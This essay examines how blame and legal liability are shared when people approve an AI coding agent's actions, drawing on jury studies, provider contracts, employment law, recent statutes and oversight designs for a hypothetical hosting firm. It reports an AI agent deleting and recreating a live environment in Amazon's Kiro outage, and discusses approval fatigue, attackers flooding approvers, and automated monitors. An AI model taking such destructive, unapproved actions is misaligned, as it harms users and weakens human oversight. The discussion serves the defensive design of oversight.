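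Dividing the fault at least let the jury hold Tesla liable while acknowledging that McGee had driven carelessly. A last-wrongdoer rule would have put all the blame on him. Awad and Levine had feared that juries would let manufacturers off when both the driver and the machine had made mistakes. This jury did not let Tesla off, though one verdict can't settle how juries usually decide such cases.

It is much harder to tell whether the jury divided the blame correctly, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with its verdict. A driver who searches for his phone while pressing the accelerator may well deserve two thirds of the blame. If the fair division was 50:50, a bias towards blaming the driver saved Tesla about $22 million in compensatory damages. Comparative fault does not correct jurors' view of the company's share if that view is biased.

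In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla a 33% share of the loss, but punitive damages made up more than four fifths of what the company was ordered to pay. Jurors set punitive damages by considering whether the company's own conduct deserves punishment, not by dividing the loss between the driver and the company.

### Three explanations

People may blame the last human because they are biased, because that human really was at fault, or because an individual's lapse is easy to prove. It is rarely possible to tell from a court case which explanation is right. The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo were the humans who acted last, and there was good evidence that they were looking away from the road, so any of the three could explain why they were blamed.

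In experiments, Awad and Levine separately varied whether a driver was human and whether the driver acted last. They found a bias against humans but no consistent bias against whoever acted last, so people don't seem to apply a version of last clear chance by instinct. An approver is both the last to act and the only human in view, so a bias against humans can look like a bias against whoever acts last.

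Real fault is the best-supported explanation for why people blame someone. In Awad and Levine's first study, a driver's mistake moved blame by 64 points, nearly four times as much as being human did when both drivers had erred. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants which parties had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and were able to do so. When those answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as large a share of the blame 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. People mostly blame those they believe could and should have prevented the harm, but they can be wrong about who that was, especially if nobody tells them who set the agent's permissions.

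The evidence is weakest on ease of proof. Awad and Levine told participants exactly what each driver had done, and people still blamed humans somewhat more, so difficulty of proof can't be the whole explanation. But no experiment described here made a company's fault easier or harder to prove while keeping the fault itself the same. The radiologist studies come closest, but a correct AI warning that makes a missed bleed look easier to find may also make missing it a worse mistake.

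If proof does matter, the hosting engineer has reason to worry. The firm's log would show the engineer's name and the ten seconds taken for each of the seven approvals. There may be no record of a decision to leave deletion unrestricted, because the firm may never have discussed it.

The car experiments did not test whether people would blame a second driver who paid full attention and still had no way to see the danger. In every crash with two drivers, the second driver made a mistake, either by swerving or by failing to step in. The loan studies come a little closer to this case. Nothing in them showed that the employee had done anything wrong, but people still put more of the responsibility on an employee who had worked with an AI. An engineer who reads every word of a misleading prompt before approving it might therefore still get some of the blame.

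## What contracts, employers and statutes say about agents' actions

Most disputes over a bad approval never reach a jury. Contracts, employment law and statutes often determine in advance who pays, and they give the approval less weight than the public does.

### Providers' terms of service

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers classified the clauses independently and found much the same terms throughout. Customers generally get the rights to whatever the tool produces and become responsible for whether it is correct, safe and lawful.

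Vendors' terms differ in detail. Replit accepts no responsibility for accuracy. OpenAI protects business customers against some legal claims about its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers rely on an agent's actions, as well as its text, at their own risk. Treude thinks such terms are coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent carries out many steps by itself. The terms treat delegating a job to an agent the same as using a tool.

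Limits on liability probably matter more than these general statements. The *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a popular coding tool, cap the company's total liability to a customer at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A freelance programmer who pays $20 a month and loses work worth $40,000 could recover at most $120, to the extent the law allows such a cap.

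Suppose the hosting firm's contract with its provider had similar terms, and the firm had paid the provider $1,000 in the previous six months. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the provider, the provider's share of the loss from seven databases would be $84,000, but the firm could recover only $1,000. The firm's clients never agreed to the cap, so they could still try to sue the provider directly. They would have to persuade a court that negligence law covers lost data, which some courts would treat as a purely financial loss.

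These caps are partly justified, because a provider that charges $20 a month can't know which customers will use the tool on irreplaceable data, and those customers can make backups. But the caps also cover mistakes that only the provider can fix. If 1,000 firms each had a $1,000 cap, the provider would owe them at most $1 million. It would then have no reason under its contracts to spend $2 million a year on clearer prompts, even if those prompts would save each firm about $18,000 a year, as in the earlier example. It might still write them to attract customers.

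### When the approver is also an agent

Farrag and Saber examined whether providers' contracts match what their products do. In August 2026 they archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents. The collection covers documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls that can block an agent's changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

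They followed a change to a program through nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the finished code. For each event they noted who may act, who acted, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. A second person, who had not seen the original labels, classified the checks by whether they were compulsory and whether a human performed them, and matched the original labels on 23 of 25 decisions.

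Their main example is Cursor, which says it is now part of SpaceX. Its terms make customers "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" anything the tool suggests. But Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a feature that can do the evaluating for them. The feature reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and can approve those below a risk level the customer sets. It withholds approval if Cursor's other AI reviewers report a problem that needs a human, but if one of those reviewers never started its check, the feature decides without it.

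If a customer writes no instructions, the approver uses criteria that Cursor manages. Cursor then supplies both the approver and its criteria, but the terms still make the customer responsible for the result. The documentation does warn that the feature is not a substitute for a full code review.

This is not strictly a contradiction, because Farrag and Saber accept that a customer can remain responsible for an evaluation after delegating it, even to the provider's own software. They object that the platform records the same kind of approval whether a person or an agent made the judgement, so nobody can use the record to check whether the customer did what the terms require.

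Cursor's terms hold the customer responsible whether an employee or Cursor's agent approves a change, so they are not a last-wrongdoer rule. A separate clause covers code that runs without review. It makes customers who turn that feature on solely responsible for its effects, including for having "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" in place. That clause addresses the deployer's earlier decisions, which is where the hosting firm went wrong. The problem is that it leaves the provider with no responsibility.

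GitHub now has a feature like Cursor's. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can authorise GitHub's AI reviewer to approve changes, though the setting is off by default. But GitHub's coding agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who asked it for a change can't approve the result either.

GitHub's contracts are less consistent. Individual users must review, test and validate output before they use it. Farrag and Saber found no such express duty in the three documents they searched that apply to customers with volume licences, who are the most likely to run agents at scale. General law may impose the duty anyway, so its absence from these documents doesn't prove that large customers needn't check.

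### No record of the check

Farrag and Saber found no record in the collected documentation that would show a customer had done the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it. Entries last 180 days, so if a client complained seven months after a bad change, the log could no longer show who had reviewed it.

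Unless the customer has made approvals compulsory, someone can read a change and merge it without submitting a review, leaving no record on the platform that they read it. Farrag and Saber cite another team's study in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Only 15.4% of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, though people may have read the others without leaving a record.

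Proving that documentation lacks something is hard. Farrag and Saber originally made eight such claims, and readers who had not made them refuted five. The claim about missing records was not one of the eight and survived separate readings of the same pages, but the five refutations are a reason for some caution. The claim also covers only what companies publish, not what they may log privately.

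If the finding is right, careful approvers are worse off too, because an engineer who spent ten minutes tracing a command through its history would have no good evidence of it.

The engineer would not normally be the "user" in these contracts, though. If a company has its own master agreement with Cursor, that agreement governs its employees' use at work. It also determines how much the provider owes the deployer, while employment law mostly determines what happens to the engineer.

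### Who pays when an employee approves

Employees who carelessly approve a destructive command at work rarely pay for the damage. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, decides how people do it, and can insure against accidents. The hosting client would probably sue under its hosting contract anyway, and the engineer is not a party to that contract.

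In many countries the employee is also legally liable. In a 1957 English case, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then, suing in the company's name, recovered the money from the driver. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. A California statute gives employees more protection by generally requiring employers to cover losses that follow directly from employees doing their jobs. German courts limit what employees owe their employers according to how careless they were, and employees owe nothing for slight carelessness.

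These protections have exceptions. A business is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, so a freelance approver could face the client's claim alone. An employer may also escape liability for an employee who acts out of spite. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee with a grudge who had leaked his colleagues' payroll data. An employer might likewise not be liable for the engineer who approves a deletion to ruin a client.

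In cases of ordinary carelessness, though, employer liability weakens part of the case against sign-offs. If the hosting firm has to compensate its clients for seven lost databases, it pays $280,000 whether or not it blames the engineer, so the sign-off doesn't make unrestricted deletion any cheaper for the firm. Restricting deletion would cut its total annual cost from $291,000 to $69,000.

The firm's contract with its clients could do that. Suppose it limits the firm's liability to $2,000 per lost database. The table uses the earlier assumptions, with the engineer reviewing each proposal for ten seconds.

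| | Review | Restriction | Payments to clients | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no restriction | $11,000 | $0 | $280,000 | $291,000 |
| Full liability, restriction | $11,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 | $69,000 |
| $2,000 cap, no restriction | $11,000 | $0 | $14,000 | $25,000 |
| $2,000 cap, restriction | $11,000 | $30,000 | $1,400 | $42,400 |

Under the liability cap in its hosting contract, the firm saves $17,400 by leaving deletion unrestricted, while its clients bear most of the $280,000 loss. The firm would need to bear about $4,760 per database before the restriction paid for itself. Unhappy clients might leave, which could easily cost the firm more than that. But the cap means that liability gives the firm no incentive to restrict deletion, and the engineer's signature doesn't change that.

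### What approvers still stand to lose

An engineer who never pays damages can still be dismissed. One who earns $120,000 a year and is then out of work for four months loses $40,000 in pay, five times the $8,000 that a jury might assign to the engineer for one careless glance. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that isn't specifically unlawful. British employees with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated properly and acted reasonably.

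Individuals also face reputational damage, professional discipline and prosecution, and vicarious liability doesn't protect them from these. An insurer can compensate a client, but it can't undo a public reprimand or a driver's probation. Unlike the lawyers who filed invented citations, most software engineers have no licence to lose, so their main risk is probably at work.

Regulators can penalize someone other than the person who acted last. After a botched computer migration in 2018 locked many customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly supervised a key supplier. The rules made a senior manager answerable for a particular area of work, so the penalty was based on his control over the project.

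The thesis about sign-offs therefore needs to be narrower. An employee's approval usually leaves the deployer paying compensation, but it can shift the personal consequences away from the managers who set the agent's permissions, because investigators who stop at the engineer's approval don't have to ask who turned down the $30,000. Those managers may care more about their own careers than about the firm's legal bills, so a firm with strong financial reasons to restrict deletion can still fail to do it.

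### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon had to explain an accident of this kind in February 2026. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, had reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's own AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. A senior employee called this and another reported outage "small but entirely foreseeable", according to GeekWire.

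Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also denied that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The permissions are the most important part of the dispute. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, with no compulsory review by a colleague. Amazon says it has since required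 peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use.

If Amazon's account is accurate, it supports the argument about control better than the phrase "user error" suggests. If someone had broader permissions than expected, the company's access system had granted them or failed to remove them. The cause could have been the engineer's own mistake, an administrator's mistake or a bad default setting. Amazon doesn't say in its statement who misconfigured the role. "User error" covers all of these possibilities, but most readers will assume it means the engineer's mistake.

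Amazon is right that an engineer with excessive permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand, and that is a reason to restrict permissions. But the agent still belongs in the explanation, because an engineer might have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a problem with it. The permissions limited how much damage anyone could do, and within those limits, if the report is accurate, Kiro chose to delete the environment.

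The published accounts don't establish whether anyone saw and approved the proposed deletion, so this isn't a clear example of a company blaming an approver. It is also unusual because Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the employer. No contract between companies could shift the loss, and the only question left was whether the product or its users were at fault. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to blame the users.

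### A sign-off rule that Amazon denied

A separate set of outages hit Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) recounts reports of four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before a meeting about the outages. A senior vice president reportedly wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site.

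According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a more senior engineer to sign off on changes they made with AI. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement. It repeated the denial publicly and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI.

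NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, gives a slightly different account in which, for 90 days, engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial, since the rule would apply to all changes to those systems, not just those by engineers who use AI. The reports don't establish exactly what rule engineers had to follow.

The reported sign-off rule would have had an advantage, because senior engineers are better at spotting mistakes, but it could also have recreated the hosting engineer's problem. If one senior engineer signed off for eight colleagues who each submitted five changes a day, proper review at 15 minutes per change would take ten hours a day. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code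 altogether". A sign-off rule won't fix that unless the company also gives reviewers enough time to review the code.

Amazon explained the March incident better on this point than the December one. It still attributes the March incident to a mistake by its engineers, but concedes that its own systems let that mistake do too much damage.

### Four laws and the last human

Legislators have started to decide in advance how much weight a human's final approval should carry. The four laws below range from the design of oversight to criminal prosecution, and none makes an employee's approval a general defence for the company.

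| Law | Who owes the duty | Who pays | What an approval changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers design for oversight, deployers assign suitable people | Companies can be fined, but these articles give victims no compensation | Neither, and an unsuitable approver may be evidence of a breach |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers answer for defective products, including software | The manufacturer, or in some cases another business in the supply chain | Nothing if a third party approved, but a victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment |
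| California's AB 316 | No new duty | Whoever is liable under existing law | It can still affect the shares of fault |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company answers for how the vehicle drives itself | Usually the vehicle's insurer, under an earlier Act | The user is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, unless they fail to take over when properly asked |

#### The EU AI Act

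Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what an approver needs for real control, but neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or expressly protects an approver who refuses to sign off.

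A company can't meet these duties just by naming an approver. If the approver has ten seconds to review an unreadable prompt, the sign-off is closer to evidence against the company than a defence. Larger companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the articles impose no fine on the individual overseer.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The hosting agent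 may never be covered. Farrag and Saber note that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk, whereas an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would be.

#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until it becomes national law, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

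Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce an injured person's compensation because a third party also made a mistake. If a defective AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse carelessly approves it, the manufacturer still owes the injured patient the full amount. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that. Victims who were careless themselves may receive less, or nothing, for example if they approved an agent's plainly worded proposal to erase their family photographs.

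Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability, so a $100 cap would not bind an injured patient. But the directive doesn't help the hosting clients, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.

#### California's AB 316

AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the hosting firm nor the provider could answer a client's claim by saying that the agent had chosen on its own to delete the database.

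Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The provider could point to the engineer's approval and ask for a smaller share. The law might make that argument more common, because a company that can no longer blame the machine may look for a person to blame. The engineer can likewise point to the prompt and the missing backups. AB 316 rules out the claim that no one is responsible, but it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

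#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The British law goes furthest in protecting the last human involved. It creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for someone who sits in position to drive an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. That person generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. The company responsible for the authorisation must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the required safety standard, and regulators can fine the company if it doesn't.

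The vehicle can prompt the user to take over, but must give them enough time to respond. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in the Tempe crash, would be far too late. Users who don't take over in the time allowed lose the immunity. Users also remain responsible for things like insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

Compensation works differently under an Act from 2018, which usually requires the insurer to pay the victims of a crash that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. It does not have to compensate the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because they negligently let the vehicle drive itself when that was inappropriate. Switching the system on can therefore still matter, much as approving an action does.

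In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The immunity will apply only if the vehicle is authorised as safe to drive itself without a person watching the road. Drivers using ordinary driver assistance will remain responsible for their driving, and so would an employee like the one in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road and take over.

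## Oversight designs that match responsibility to control

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles will protect the user by making a company responsible for the driving. The hosting firm could protect its engineer similarly by making whoever controls the agent's permissions responsible for lost data. Or it could keep the engineer responsible and provide the time and information the job requires. Most organisations will need some of both, because even a well-equipped engineer can't buy backups, and limiting the agent's permissions won't remove every decision that needs human judgement.

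### Giving the approver enough control

The most common proposal is to ask for human approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second requires more approvals, but after 300 harmless requests the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. Requiring approval only for serious or irreversible actions gives the reviewer more time for each and makes dangerous actions a larger share of the requests.

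Large platforms already sort actions this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%.

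The case study gives the savings on software licences but no error rates, so we can't tell whether Dayos sorted its requests correctly. Bad sorting is the main way this design fails. For example, Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but someone whose access is revoked still knows what they have read. Sorting also involves a trade-off. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

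Too many prompts can leave people with no control. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Eighty of the reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Even a short command can be hard to judge, since approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

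An approver can also review a whole plan before the agent starts, which lets them judge the full course of action while refusing would waste little work. This may be why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. IMDA adds that it may be more productive to let the approver edit the plan. Review takes time upfront, and it does little good if the plan is vague (for example, "free up disk space" would cover almost any deletion) or the agent departs from it.

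In another of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses hardware to block its payroll agent from going outside set limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. An overpayment to one employee could still get through if the total stayed under the maximum.

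Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to specify the agent's purposes, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask, as well as its limits. In their example, an agent declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense on its own, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. A prompt about a single meeting wouldn't reveal this, so the head has to inspect the agent's record regularly and revise its instructions.

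Approvers need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues' most effective approval screen took its facts from a separate program that records what the agent does and tracks where each file came from. It showed the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. Comprehension was 81.7% with this screen and 57.1% with a short description of the action.

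IMDA advises keeping approval requests short instead of showing long logs. In this experiment, more evidence led to better decisions, but it doubled the median decision time and raised the average score on a standard workload questionnaire from 27.3 to 43.0. The evidence also depends on complete records. When the recording program received only part of its data, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with full data. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether approvers would notice one.

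Workload limits address the shortage of time. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A firm could then limit one person's daily approvals and let further proposals wait or send them to someone else. The limit would mean delays or more staff, but it would also protect against attackers who flood an approver with requests, because the flood would stop the agent's work instead of producing careless approvals.

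No experiment described here tests a cap directly. Anthropic's testers became worse at detection over a session, which is a reason to expect a cap to help. But an engineer with three minutes per proposal can still spend only ten seconds reading it.

Protected refusal means that the approver can stop an action without being penalized. The job goes on hold, the agent can't try another route without new approval, and the refusal doesn't count against the engineer's performance. IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when no supervisor is available. The protection has to cover mistaken refusals made in good faith. Htin describes social workers who may be blamed for ignoring the software if they override it and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they obey it.

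There is little direct evidence for protecting refusals, although people do correct fewer AI suggestions when correcting them takes extra effort. A form can accidentally add that effort by asking for a reason only when the engineer refuses, which makes approval the easier choice. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for either approval or refusal. But too much protection can delay harmless work, because an engineer who risks nothing by refusing may refuse whenever in doubt.

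A firm also needs to know whether these measures work. Planting known errors can reveal how many dangerous proposals someone missed, which refusal rates and response times can't. The firm can do this safely with the method from Anthropic's experiment, changing only the text of the prompt so that a mistaken approval does no damage.

Suppose the hosting firm plants 50 dangerous proposals a year and the engineer catches 40. The 95% confidence interval for the engineer's true detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish this engineer from one who catches 30%. Planting errors also makes dangerous proposals less rare, which should improve detection. The planted errors take little time, but engineers may resent the deception or learn to recognise the fakes. Ranking engineers by their scores would be a mistake, because if four engineers all miss the same planted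 deletion, the screen is probably the cause.

### Leaving responsibility with whoever has control

Narrow permissions take the most dangerous decisions away from the approver. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and never more authority than the person who authorises it has. It prefers access controls to written instructions, because an agent can't call a tool it has no access to. The people who set the permissions, and can change them, then carry most of the responsibility.

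Anthropic describes isolating an agent from other systems as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users tend to loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a permission prompt, and many of those rules would allow almost anything.

Making actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days, helps only if somebody notices the error in time and the stored copy works. The storage costs money, and some harms can't be reversed, such as an agent emailing a confidential file to a competitor.

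Automated checks can replace most routine prompts. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring program without human reviewers. It blocked any action that it judged to break the user's rules or couldn't assess. Successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 against one agent, and from 58 to 7 against another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When records were incomplete, though, blocking every action the program couldn't assess cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

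Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The checker hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the work for an hour, and will need good evidence and enough time to judge an unusual case. If the checker lets a harmful command through, it would be unfair to blame a user who never saw it. The provider should answer for how the checker works, and the deployer for deciding to rely on it.

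A responsibility schedule lists the decisions about an agent and names in advance who answers for each. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides responsibility this way for agents that draft internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the task suits an agent, a risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system monitors changes to the model, and users check the drafts before relying on them. For smaller companies, *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a one-page "agent charter" that names a human owner, the allowed and forbidden actions, and the shutdown procedure. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether the charter works.

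Schedules are easy to write, partly because a firm can put someone's name beside a task without giving them a budget. The hosting firm could make the engineer responsible for protecting client data and still refuse to pay for backups. Before agreeing to a schedule, each person on it should ask whether they could change what they will answer for.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stronger measure, the "liability firebreak", for chains in which one agent hands work to others. At a firebreak, an agent must either assume full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent has no money, so the company running it would have to accept the liability. Most companies would presumably rather have the agent ask a human, so every difficult question about liability could lead to another approval prompt.

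An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover someone else's loss. If the provider promised to cover losses from misleading prompts, it would have a financial reason to write clearer ones, and the hosting firm could recover more than a typical liability cap allows. The provider would probably charge for this, and might be unable to pay a very large claim. The firm should also check that the indemnity doesn't exclude actions a user has approved, because that exclusion would bring back the last-wrongdoer rule by contract.

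After a loss, an incident review should trace the earlier decisions as well as the approval. Reviewers at the hosting firm might start with the engineer's ten-second approval on a Tuesday in September. They might then find that the prompt omitted a login from that morning, that one manager had doubled the engineer's workload in June, and that another had rejected a $30,000 request for restrictions and backups in March. Each finding identifies something a particular person can change before the next loss. A firm may be tempted to stop at "user error" because reviews take time and produce documents that a claimant may be able to obtain. A reviewer who reports to the manager who rejected the request may also be tempted to stop there.

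### Htin's proposed duties and Singapore's framework

Htin's proposal, in the Harvard JOLT Digest, and Singapore's framework both treat a human's mere presence as inadequate. Htin proposes duties for courts to apply in negligence cases, while MDDI describes Singapore's framework as guidance. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

| | Htin's proposal | Singapore's framework |
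|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Design the approver's job around human limits, with deliberate pauses, aids to judgement and training in how the AI fails | Limit what the agent can do, choose checkpoints, and train and audit approvers |
| Developer or provider | Show that it followed a recognised safety standard, or face a presumption of negligence after an unexplained harm | Agree obligations with the deployer by contract |
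| After release | Developer and deployer both monitor the system, and deployers report major failures and near misses to a central database | Organisations monitor, log and test their agents |
| If a company falls short | A court can award damages | No penalty under the framework, but existing law still applies |

Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the role properly, especially for high-risk uses. Htin's example of a deliberate pause is a sentencing system that makes a judge enter reasons before seeing the software's risk score. An engineer reviewing an agent's proposals could do something similar for a few a day, but not for 200.

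A more serious problem is that Htin's proposed duty for deployers covers the approver's role, not the agent's permissions. Under it, the hosting firm could give the approver a better screen and more training and still leave deletion unrestricted. A court might still find the firm negligent under the Hand test, which Htin also uses, but the proposed duty wouldn't lead directly to that finding.

Singapore's framework starts with permissions, which suits the hosting case better. It is weaker on providers. IMDA advises deployers to clarify obligations in their contracts and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain, but a small hosting firm usually can't renegotiate a large provider's terms. Htin's presumption of negligence would put pressure on the provider even if its customers had no bargaining power.

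That pressure might not be enough, because Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. A provider could have perfect risk documentation and still use a prompt that describes destructive commands as routine clean-ups. The presumption would help in the hosting case only if the client could rebut the documentation with evidence about the prompt.

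### What an approval record should contain

To decide whether anyone met these duties, a court needs to know what the approver could see and do. A name and a time don't establish that. A useful record of one of the hosting firm's bad approvals would look more like this:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the screen, which called the deletion a routine clean-up | Whether the danger was visible |
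| How long the approver had and took | Ten seconds, on the 143rd of 200 proposals that day | Whether the approver was careless or overloaded |
| The alternatives | Approve or refuse, with no option to archive the data | Whether a safer choice existed |
| Who set the permissions | The head of infrastructure, in March, with no backups | Which earlier decision made the loss possible |
| What refusal would have done | Put the job on hold, with the disk full in six days | Whether the approver could realistically refuse |
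| What ran | The exact command | Whether it matched what the approver saw |

Suppose two engineers each spend ten seconds reviewing a deletion before approving it, and each deletion destroys $40,000 of data. Without further details, the two approvals would look the same. The first engineer has the record above. The second was reviewing the third of four proposals that day, with three minutes set aside for each, and the record includes a warning that someone had logged into the database an hour earlier. A jury might put 5% of the fault ($2,000) on the first engineer and 50% ($20,000) on the second.

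The record could also make things worse for approvers. "Ten seconds" is precise and easy for a jury to remember, but it can mislead, because an engineer who had investigated the same database the day before might need only ten seconds. If managers started judging engineers by these times, the engineers would probably all leave the window open for three minutes, whether or not they were reviewing the action.

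A firm can reduce this risk by keeping earlier decisions in the same file, including rejected requests for money or staff. The file should also include the results of planted tests. If other engineers usually missed the same kind of deletion on the same screen, that is good evidence in defense of an engineer who missed a real one. Engineers should be able to get copies of their own records, because they can't rely on the firm to produce them in a dispute. The log should also be hard to alter, like the one Terminal 3 keeps of each step its payroll agent takes, including the actions its hardware blocks.

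### Redesigning the hosting checkpoint

The hosting firm could rebuild its checkpoint in six steps.

1. It removes the agent's power to erase client data permanently. The agent can only move data to a holding area, where it stays for 30 days, and the firm tests every month that its backups work.
2. Software sorts the 50,000 proposals. The agent can read logs and clear listed temporary files without asking, and can never change its own permissions or the backups. About 1,000 proposals a year, or four a day, still need approval.
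3. A separate program checks who owns the data, when anyone last used it and whether a backup exists. It blocks the deletion of any database that someone has used in the past 30 days. If it can't find the answer, the screen displays that gap.
4. The engineer gets three minutes for each proposal, which takes 12 minutes a day. That is about 50 hours a year, compared with 139 under the old system.
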